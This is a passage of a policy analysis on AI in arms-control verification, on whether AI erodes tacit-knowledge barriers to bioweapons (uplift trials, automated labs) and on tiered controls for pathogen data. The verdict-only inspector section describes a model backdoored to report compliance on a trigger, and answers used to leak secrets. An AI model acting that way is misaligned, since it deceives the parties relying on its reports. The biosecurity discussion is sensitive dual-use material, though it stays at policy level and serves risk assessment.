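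Detecting every violator would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Confirming each alert with a second check that has the same error rates raises that share to 94 percent, though it misses slightly more violators. But the second check must be independent of the first. Another model run on the same photograph probably isn't, because both models could mistake the same warehouse for an enrichment plant. A site visit is much closer to independent, so permission to visit is more valuable than a somewhat better model.

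The European camera tool mostly avoids the shortage of example violations because it looks for relevant activity, most of which is legal. An operator who moves a container of spent fuel creates a useful example whether or not the move was allowed. An inspector then checks whether the operator declared the move. Models can do a lot of this work without any examples of cheating in their training data.

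Simulation can supply some of the missing examples of violations when scientists know the physics. A programmer can remove some fuel rods from a simulated fuel assembly and calculate how its radiation would change. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, reports that simulations provided training and test data for models that check spent fuel. The models were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not enough to work on their own. The models have probably improved in the five years since, but a simulation still leaves out whatever its programmers didn't think of, such as a dirty detector or an unexpected nearby source of radiation.

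Inspectors can also stage violations by moving a dummy container at night or hiding an object behind a pillar. This would show whether a system notices those particular tricks and give developers real images instead of simulated ones. The IAEA already models a violation on paper. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that experts from member states helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing roughly a bomb's worth of material. The agency uses this model to estimate how fast a state could build a bomb and to decide where to concentrate its checks.

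Inspectors cannot learn from either method how often states cheat or what a clever government would do after studying the inspectors' exercises. A model that catches every staged violation may have learned the habits of the people who staged them. The workshop report recommends trying synthetic data while testing whether it helps in real conditions. That seems right, but such a test would lack real violations.

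### Access that the inspected state can withdraw

Placing sensors inside a country requires that country's permission. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

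The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than half a century. In late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had still not begun. The old inspection records would give a model a good deal of training data on Russian bases before 2020 but little on what has changed since.

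The IAEA lost access in Iran much more suddenly. Before June 2025 its inspectors worked there almost every day. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel attacked before they could, the United States later joined in, and the visit never took place. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location.

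By November 2025, the IAEA (2025) had resumed inspections at many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In March, the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran was still refusing access to the damaged sites, and in June the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that the conflict was harming the whole system of nuclear safeguards. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

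The agency therefore can't say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are, or whether they still exist in the same form. After the first attacks, it reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of such uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). In November 2026, more than a year later, it reported that it could not rule out diversion to a weapons programme. This reflects missing information and, as Libnanews points out, isn't evidence that Iran diverted anything.

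Access is clearly the bottleneck here. A better model might find more in satellite images, such as trucks at a tunnel entrance, but it couldn't weigh the uranium inside the tunnel or confirm that a container's contents still match its label.

Inspectors can lack access even in peacetime. As of June 2025, thirteen states had an older kind of agreement that suspends both their duty to give the IAEA an initial report on their nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about these states. To do so, it would need their agreements to change, and better data analysis would not be a substitute.

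### An inspector that reports only a verdict

States often refuse access because they fear what inspectors will learn, so an inspector that can keep secrets might get into more places. Forethought suggests that AI systems could do this. An AI system could look at everything in a missile factory, answer one agreed question such as "Are there more than 50 missiles here?", and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember the factory's layout.

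This would extend the idea of an information barrier from a single measurement to a whole site. The AI could read maintenance logs, watch footage and ask to see a locked room, none of which existing barriers can do. Even a host that is complying with the treaty might reasonably refuse to let foreign officials do these things.

The host would first have to verify that only the answer gets out. A hidden radio is the obvious danger, but the answers can also leak secrets. Each yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, so twenty answers could distinguish between $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities. An inspecting state that secretly influenced the model could use innocent-looking answers to send home details of a design. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and keep them few.

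The inspecting state has almost the opposite worries. The host could feed the system old footage, show it the same empty hall twice, or replace the agreed model with one that always reports compliance. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle the equipment. A common proposal is to build ten identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random for use. The inspector can then take others home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one of the ten, the inspector has only a one in ten chance of choosing it for use.

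Taking a device apart to check it works well for a simple circuit but poorly for a large AI model. A digital fingerprint can prove that the device contains the agreed model file, but not that the model will report accurately. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to report compliance whenever it detects a trigger, such as a blue sticker on a door, and nobody can currently find every such trick by examining billions of parameters. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, presents a machine-learning barrier for ordinary commercial computers. The paper still describes building a barrier that the parties can authenticate as the hardest part of verification.

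Training a classifier to recognize warheads is also a problem because only the host has real data on its own warheads. The inspector would have to trust a model trained by the host, but the host would have to reveal its secrets to let the inspector train one. Sweany and colleagues' system needs no training data because it compares two objects directly. For a narrow question like this, a simple device seems better than a trained classifier.

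Cryptography could reduce how much either side has to take on trust. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a digital passport for each warhead. For each event in the warhead's life, its owner publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner can't change the contents later without anyone noticing, but can prove facts about them, such as that the total is below a limit, without revealing them. The owner could still enter false records from the start, so someone would have to check at least some of the records against real warheads.

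If the system works as designed and reports a violation, the accused government will deny it, and the inspecting side will have no evidence to show because the system was designed to keep anyone from seeing the data. With the error rates in the earlier example, 85 percent of such reports would be false. Few governments would abandon a treaty on that basis. A report would be more useful if the parties agreed beforehand that it triggers a second step, such as a visit by human inspectors. But the host would then have to admit people at least sometimes, and it could refuse when they asked to come.

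Iran is a hard test of the idea because secrecy is part of the dispute. In November 2026 the United States offered 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could turn inspectors into spies, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The head of the IAEA replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. A cash reward would not tempt an AI system, so Iran might find one more reassuring than human inspectors, provided nobody could bribe the people who maintain it.

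But Iran's main objection is the threat of attack. In a letter that the IAEA (2026) quotes, Iran called the normal application of safeguards "legally untenable" under those conditions. Even confirming only that the uranium is safely stored at a particular site would reveal to an attacker where to bomb. Iran could carry a sealed device to a secret location, but the inspectors would then struggle to know what Iran had shown it. Confidential AI could help when two governments want a deal but worry about exposing designs or trade secrets. It helps much less when a state fears being bombed or has decided not to cooperate.

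### Checks on AI development

Most of the data for checking an agreement to limit AI development doesn't exist yet. Inspectors might want to know who owns each advanced chip, where it is, and whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The IAEA can learn from decades of records on nuclear plants, but no international inspectorate has comparable records for AI, and there are no confirmed violations to learn from.

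Some of this data would be fairly easy to create. A company could run ordinary work and a forbidden training run in its own data centre, record the power use and network traffic of both, and give inspectors labelled examples within weeks. The violations would be staged, so a developer who wanted to cheat might disguise a real one better. But building the dataset wouldn't require access to a rival's secrets, and researchers could start before anyone had negotiated a treaty.

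## Hands-on laboratory knowledge as a barrier to weapons work

Much of what an experienced laboratory worker knows has never been recorded, unlike secret cables or inspection footage, so developers can't train a model on it and newcomers can't look it up. If weapons work depends on that knowledge, AI skill at it could lag behind even as models get better at everything people write down.

### What people know but don't write down

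Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge people could put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, defines it in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* as skills and ways of doing things that "cannot be articulated in words". Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, describe it as hands-on skills that "cannot be easily verbalized". No text could replace tacit knowledge if the stricter definition is right, but under the looser one a patient expert or a good model might be able to explain a lot of it.

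People could write down some hands-on laboratory knowledge but never have. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of a researcher who knows that one incubator runs hot in warm weather. Nobody would put this in a published protocol, but the researcher could explain it in a sentence to a newcomer or to a developer who paid for training data.

Other know-how consists of manual and visual skills gained through practice. A protocol may tell the reader to handle a liquid "gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument. Experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure without thinking. They may not even know they do it, so asking them wouldn't help much, and newcomers usually have to learn by watching and repeating.

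A team can also know things that none of its members knows alone. One person may be good at growing a culture and another at purifying what it produces, and over the years each learns to adjust to the other's habits. Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge and says it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She thinks people who expect AI to overcome the barrier treat all tacit knowledge as if it were unwritten tips.

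### Weapons programmes that had the instructions

In 1995, after interviewing nuclear bomb designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that equations and computer programs were not enough to design a weapon. Designers also relied on judgement they had learned from older colleagues and from nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, much of this judgement would disappear, and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". But nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the need for such judgement hasn't stopped every determined government, though it probably slowed some of them.

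Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the facility still took five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

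In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that her research draws on an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. Former weapons scientists may remember their own skill as more important than it was. The Soviet Union also wanted to produce the weapon on a scale that a small group wouldn't attempt. But the Stepnogorsk facility still needed help, even though it had a superpower's backing and samples of the agent, which a small group would probably lack.

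The case is better evidence about documents than about AI, because people can ask a model why an experiment failed and get a suggestion within seconds, which they can't do with a written protocol. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people without enough initial skill can't tell whether the suggestion is right, and that even correct advice doesn't give them the skill to carry it out.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated billion dollars and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages. Olvera attributes the failure to inexperience with those particular steps. But a reader who has worked with DNA commented on her essay that the cult was freakishly incompetent, and that basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the laboratory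 work she describes. The reader also pointed to a religious group in Oregon whose much simpler attack in 1984 did make people ill. With so few terrorist cases, it is hard to separate the effects of missing tacit knowledge from those of bad management.

### The argument that words are enough

In a paper published by the research organisation RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the tacit knowledge barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training, and they review scientists' efforts to document how to construct viruses. From these cases they list "elements of success" that a model can describe in words, such as how to acquire materials and carry out procedures. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance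 accurate.

The Norwegian case is a single success. To learn how much training matters, researchers would also have to count the people who tried and failed, most of whom never become known. Contamination is also a bigger problem in biology than in chemistry. Olvera explains that a trace of it usually makes no difference in a chemical mixture, but a single stray bacterium in a culture can multiply until it takes over.

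Testing the models' guidance was more direct, but no novice tried to follow it. The test therefore shows that models can describe the procedure, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. Harvard's Belfer Center, whose position is close to Brent and McKelvey's, thinks models can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience, and counts this among the most immediate risks.

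### Written tests of uplift

Trials can test these claims by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is *uplift*, or how much more people achieve with an AI system than with other resources.

Early trials found that AI helped people little, even with written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of their answers, which could have been due to chance. RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with AI and plans made without it.

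Later models did much better on written questions. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. The best model in the original study answered 43.8 percent correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1 percent. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that such systems could turn amateurs into capable threats, because people previously needed years of training and supervision before they could begin to acquire these skills.

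In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices answered questions from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They reportedly also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices seem to have asked the wrong questions or distrusted good answers.

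### Trials at the laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, also had access to leading models. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

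Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them safety training and a fully equipped laboratory. They could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

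| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Average forecast for this by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the first row is weak evidence on whether models help. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes both no benefit and a doubling, but a fourfold effect like the one on written tests is unlikely.

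Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference in growing cells was also statistically significant.

Over half of the internet-only group learned cell culture without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Practice and online resources can apparently replace mentorship for some tacit skills, which supports Brent and McKelvey's view. The other two tasks proved much harder than the researchers had expected, so this doesn't necessarily apply to them.

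Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biological laboratory. Participants tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, the group using it would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance.

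After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the internet group, but the results it describes for each attempt add up to only two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the successes don't show what novices can do alone. The researchers present the pilot mainly as a lesson in how to run such studies.

Both trials tested novices with models that are now more than a year old, and no public bench trial of 2026 models appears to exist. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of Hong's co-authors puts the cost of their trial at 1.9 million dollars. Cost was a smaller obstacle than finding skilled staff and keeping up with the technology, as companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

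### Why the written and bench results differ

Some of the gap may come from wrong advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, a computer problem that requires no manual skill.

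The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate of the hands-on part looks very different depending on whom one counts:

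$$\frac{12}{56}\approx 21\%,\qquad \frac{12}{29}\approx 41\%.$$

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that some failures that seemed to come from a lack of hand skill came from a lack of information. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so tacit knowledge could still matter a lot.

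The chance to try again may also have hidden some uplift. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A person with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Doubling the success rate to 20 percent raises this only to 99 percent, but halves the average number of attempts needed from ten to five. Cell culture roughly fits this pattern, since participants with models needed fewer attempts and less time but didn't succeed much more often. For a patient group, a model's main benefit on such tasks might be speed. On harder tasks, where people run out of time after a few attempts, better advice should have more effect on whether they succeed.

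Novices may also get less help from a model than its benchmark scores suggest. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know which details matter. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. METR warns that trials could therefore underestimate real-world risk, since people may learn to use the models better and other companies may build tools on top of them. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

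Real experiments are also messier than exam questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records a laboratory had when it made a real decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and it treats the laboratory's actual decision as the correct answer, so it may mark down a different but equally good experiment. Still, the results suggest that some of the strongest current models are weak at judging which experiment to run next.

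In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which leave out many of the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations common in everyday lab work.

### People who already have laboratory skills

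Novices have the most tacit knowledge to acquire, so a model's written advice may be least useful to them. A trained biologist moving into a neighbouring field already has practical laboratory skills and can often spot a bad suggestion. The knowledge this biologist lacks may be the kind that models supply. Chan and colleagues likewise expect specialists in adjacent fields to use AI as a bridge between disciplines, while experts in the relevant field mainly gain speed and help with problems.

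Trials with experts have so far tested planning on paper. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reportedly describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs planned how to carry out dangerous biological work. Those with the model scored 64 percent, against 37 percent for those with only the internet, but the graders judged no plan fully viable. The effect was larger than in the early trials, and the participants could probably carry out more of a plan than a novice could.

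No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers successfully edited genes using CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans such experiments. This shows that people with some training can use AI advice in a real laboratory, but not how well they would have done without it.

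States might get a smaller proportional benefit from AI because they already employ good scientists. But Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated equipment. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a weapons programme must also join many stages together, and that the need to avoid detection often hampers a secret programme's learning. The trials measure laboratory tasks one at a time, so they can't show how much AI would help a programme join those stages.

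### Video guidance

Some tacit knowledge is easier to show than to describe. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Revill and Jefferson argue that advances in information and communications technology have already eroded parts of the tacit knowledge barrier, so AI would continue an older trend.

An AI that watches through a camera could in principle do more than a recorded video, because it could correct mistakes as they happen, but the first attempts were poor. Romero-Severson and colleagues initially gave volunteers ChatGPT with video and sound, but the volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the red button error, although its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

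Better vision would probably stop AI models from referring to buttons that don't exist, and it might help people judge whether cells look healthy. Touch is harder to convey. A camera can show that someone is moving too fast, but the person still has to practise to get the movement right. Video guidance might therefore shorten an apprenticeship considerably without removing the need for one.

### Coding agents and design software

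AI agents can also do skilled computer work. Biologists use specialised software to predict what a protein will do or to propose new proteins, and running it used to require programming and some knowledge of the field. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents can now carry out some design workflows by themselves. This lets less experienced people use the software and experts test many more designs.

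*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on tasks that combine biology and programming. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a follow-up experiment, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA. Together, the model and the robot replaced a programmer and a lab worker, but only because someone had already installed and stocked the robot.

More designs don't help much if nobody can make and test them. As coding agents improve, the main constraint on a weapons programme may therefore shift towards physical work, or towards the specialised data that design software needs. Righetti and colleagues recommend checks where a digital design becomes a physical object, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a skilled coding agent has more trouble getting around these than around safeguards inside software.

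### Automated and contract laboratories

Robots could remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill altogether. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. Robots made and measured the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that the system tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram. People mainly prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines.

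Humans had already chosen the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could experiment, though, as Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. The biggest improvement came when they gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, but they improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to the model. The process also suits robots unusually well, because it repeats small variations of one procedure and involves no living cells.

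Robots have begun to do more delicate work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Growing cells is one of the skills that supposedly require a mentor. But *LabVLA* (2026), which trains robots for laboratory work, warns of a substantial gap between its performance on tests and what a scientist would need to trust a system with a real experiment. Equipment drifts, materials vary and samples get contaminated in ways that a clean test leaves out.

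An AI that knows the science can't necessarily run the equipment either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents operated a powerful microscope. Agents that were good at answering questions about the subject were not reliably good at using the microscope, much as good exam scores didn't translate into success for Hong and colleagues' novices.

Most laboratories have not yet seen much of this. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports on a spring 2026 Pistoia Alliance survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 percent saw it doing so at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that similarly found researchers use AI a great deal but get less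 help from it in the laboratory. Both findings describe current use, which could change fairly quickly as equipment improves.

According to Olvera, experts have to calibrate an automated system for each new procedure, so automation moves tacit knowledge from the scientist to the machine's settings rather than eliminating it. A customer can then use that knowledge without having learned it. Ginkgo already lets scientists submit a procedure in plain language and get an immediate price for running it on its robots.

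A person who relies on such a service needs the company's permission instead of hands-on laboratory skill. The barrier then becomes an access bottleneck, and its strength depends on how carefully the company checks its customers and their orders. Olvera thinks no legitimate laboratory would turn synthetic DNA into a living pathogen for a client, but she assumes proper regulation and notes that the rules aren't yet in place. A government with its own automated laboratory wouldn't need a company's permission.

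## Controlling specialised datasets for weapons work

An automated laboratory can make and test what a design model proposes, but the model first needs data to learn from. Some researchers therefore want to restrict the small part of biological data that could most help a model design a dangerous pathogen. Whether the restriction would delay this skill depends on how hard the data is to replace.

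### Why biological models need measurements

Biological models can't generate their own training data the way AlphaGo did, because nobody knows most of the rules that connect a genetic sequence to what an organism does. For this reason, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predicts that biological models will keep learning from large datasets.

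Sequences are fairly easy to collect, because machines read them quickly and public databases hold huge numbers of them. Functional data takes more work. Someone has to make each altered protein or organism, run an experiment on it and record what happens. The number of possible alterations also grows very fast. In an ordinary enzyme of 200 amino acids, each position could hold any of 19 alternatives, which gives 3,800 single changes. The number of ways to change two positions at once is

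$$\binom{200}{2}\times 19^2=19{,}900\times 361\approx 7.2\text{ million}.$$

Laboratories can measure thousands of variants at once for some properties, but they can't measure every combination, so a model has to predict most of them from a sample.

Measurements from different laboratories are also hard to combine. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* explains that results vary because living systems and experiments both vary, so people must check and label the data before a model can learn much from it. A blog post on the National Academies' report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

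In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) identify limited functional data as a current barrier to more capable biological models. They expect this barrier to weaken because machines do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers can rent some of those machines remotely.

### Five levels of data

Several of the same researchers have proposed controls on the most worrying data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a short article in *Science*, sets out a system of Biosecurity Data Levels. Around the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, a 1975 conference on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by an overlapping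 group, gives the details of the proposal.

| Level | What a model could learn, in general terms | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern | Open to all | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Activity logs, download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | The same, plus security keys and watermarks for tracing leaks |
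| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use | The same, plus a secure research environment and decoy data |
| 4 | What makes a virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | Screening beforehand | A secure research environment with still closer tracking |

The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0. A dataset's level does not depend on the biosafety level of the laboratory that produced it, although the names resemble each other.

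The upper levels focus on functional data because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a genome alone is a poor guide to how a virus behaves. Cells and organisms are complex and noisy, so small genetic changes can have effects that are hard to predict. If that assumption is right, governments could limit what models can do by restricting access to a fairly small number of measurements, while leaving most biological data open.

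Under the proposal, researchers would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

The board would have a difficult job. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules, and they criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what results are "reasonably anticipated". But their draft definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They acknowledge that someone still has to turn the definitions into objective rules that specify virus families, traits and amounts of data.

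### Bringing the code to the data

The main safeguard for the most sensitive data is a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way with health records.

AI training makes datasets harder to control because a trained model may retain some of the data in its parameters. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep the raw model inside the environment, so people could use it only there. The US health programme All of Us similarly lets researchers build a model on its data but not take the model away. The National Academies thinks this limits the programme's value for AI development, though the programme shows that the whole process, from data to finished tool, can take place in one controlled system.

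A secure environment helps because every downloaded copy is another chance for a leak. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements with All of Us. If that many institutions each held a copy of a dataset, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be

$$1-0.999^{1038}\approx 65\%.$$

With 20 institutions it would be about 2 percent.

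These environments are expensive and have mostly supported health research, not large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one so small laboratories can comply. Some of the technology may also be inadequate. The level 3 safeguards that Bloomfield and colleagues propose include confidential computing, which is meant to hide data even from the people who run the computer. But the same researchers say that durably hiding sensitive data during research is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

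Researchers also worry about delays. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. This is why the proposal includes deadlines and appeals.

### Data that is already public

The proposed rules would apply only to new data. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Anyone can also use the public data to cheaply restore a skill that a developer filtered out of a model.

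The rules would therefore limit future improvement but leave today's risk in place. Suppose the relevant data doubles every two years and all new data goes into secure environments. After six years, outsiders would have only an eighth of the total, but they would still have everything that is public now and could train better models on it. The rules would delay a dangerous model for a long time if new measurements contain most of what it needs, but only briefly if public data is already nearly sufficient.

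Nobody seems to have measured which is true. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could gain meaningful time but that "nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it would". Researchers could test this by training models on the functional data available at different dates and seeing how quickly they improve. Steady gains would suggest that restricting the next few years of data is worthwhile.

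Restricting new data could also make it safer to openly release models trained on filtered data, because outsiders couldn't easily get the data that was left out. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls could help open-source developers.

### Could sequences be enough?

Sequence databases contain some information about function. If a position in a protein is the same in thousands of species, a mutation there probably breaks the protein. This is how Maiwald and colleagues' models could rank mutations after training on sequences alone.

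Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness without extra functional data. They cite King and colleagues, who used genome models in 2025 to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise their framework if biological models can generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data. The revised rules might have to restrict many more sequences. This would hinder science more, and it would be less effective because so many of the sequences are already public.

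Sequences probably can't replace functional data completely. They mostly show which variants survived in nature, and survival depends on many traits, so any single trait is hard to learn from them. But larger models might need functional data less. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with and without functional data at several sizes, as the protein study did for viral sequences. If the performance gap shrank as models grew, the proposal's central assumption would look doubtful.

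The National Academies raises a more basic objection, that people can't tell in advance which data is risky. A developer might want a model to predict that a virus used in gene therapy is harmless, but not what would make another virus more harmful. Both predictions may rely on the same data. The Academies concludes that developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which it considers impractical.

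The filtering experiments answer part of this objection, since removing viral proteins did little harm to a protein model's other predictions. But a filter like this makes both helpful and harmful predictions about viruses less accurate, which is what the Academies worry about. Tiered access avoids some of this loss because vaccine researchers could still train on the data in a secure environment, although doing so would be slower and less convenient.

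Combining datasets that are harmless on their own can also produce dangerous information. Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won’t eliminate data boundaries* (2026) calls this "mosaic risk" and warns that AI systems can connect datasets faster than people can keep track. A system that classifies one dataset at a time could easily miss this risk, although the proposed monitoring would look for unusual combinations of downloads.

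### When a new disease appears

Restrictions could do the most harm at the start of an outbreak, when researchers urgently need data on a new virus. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.
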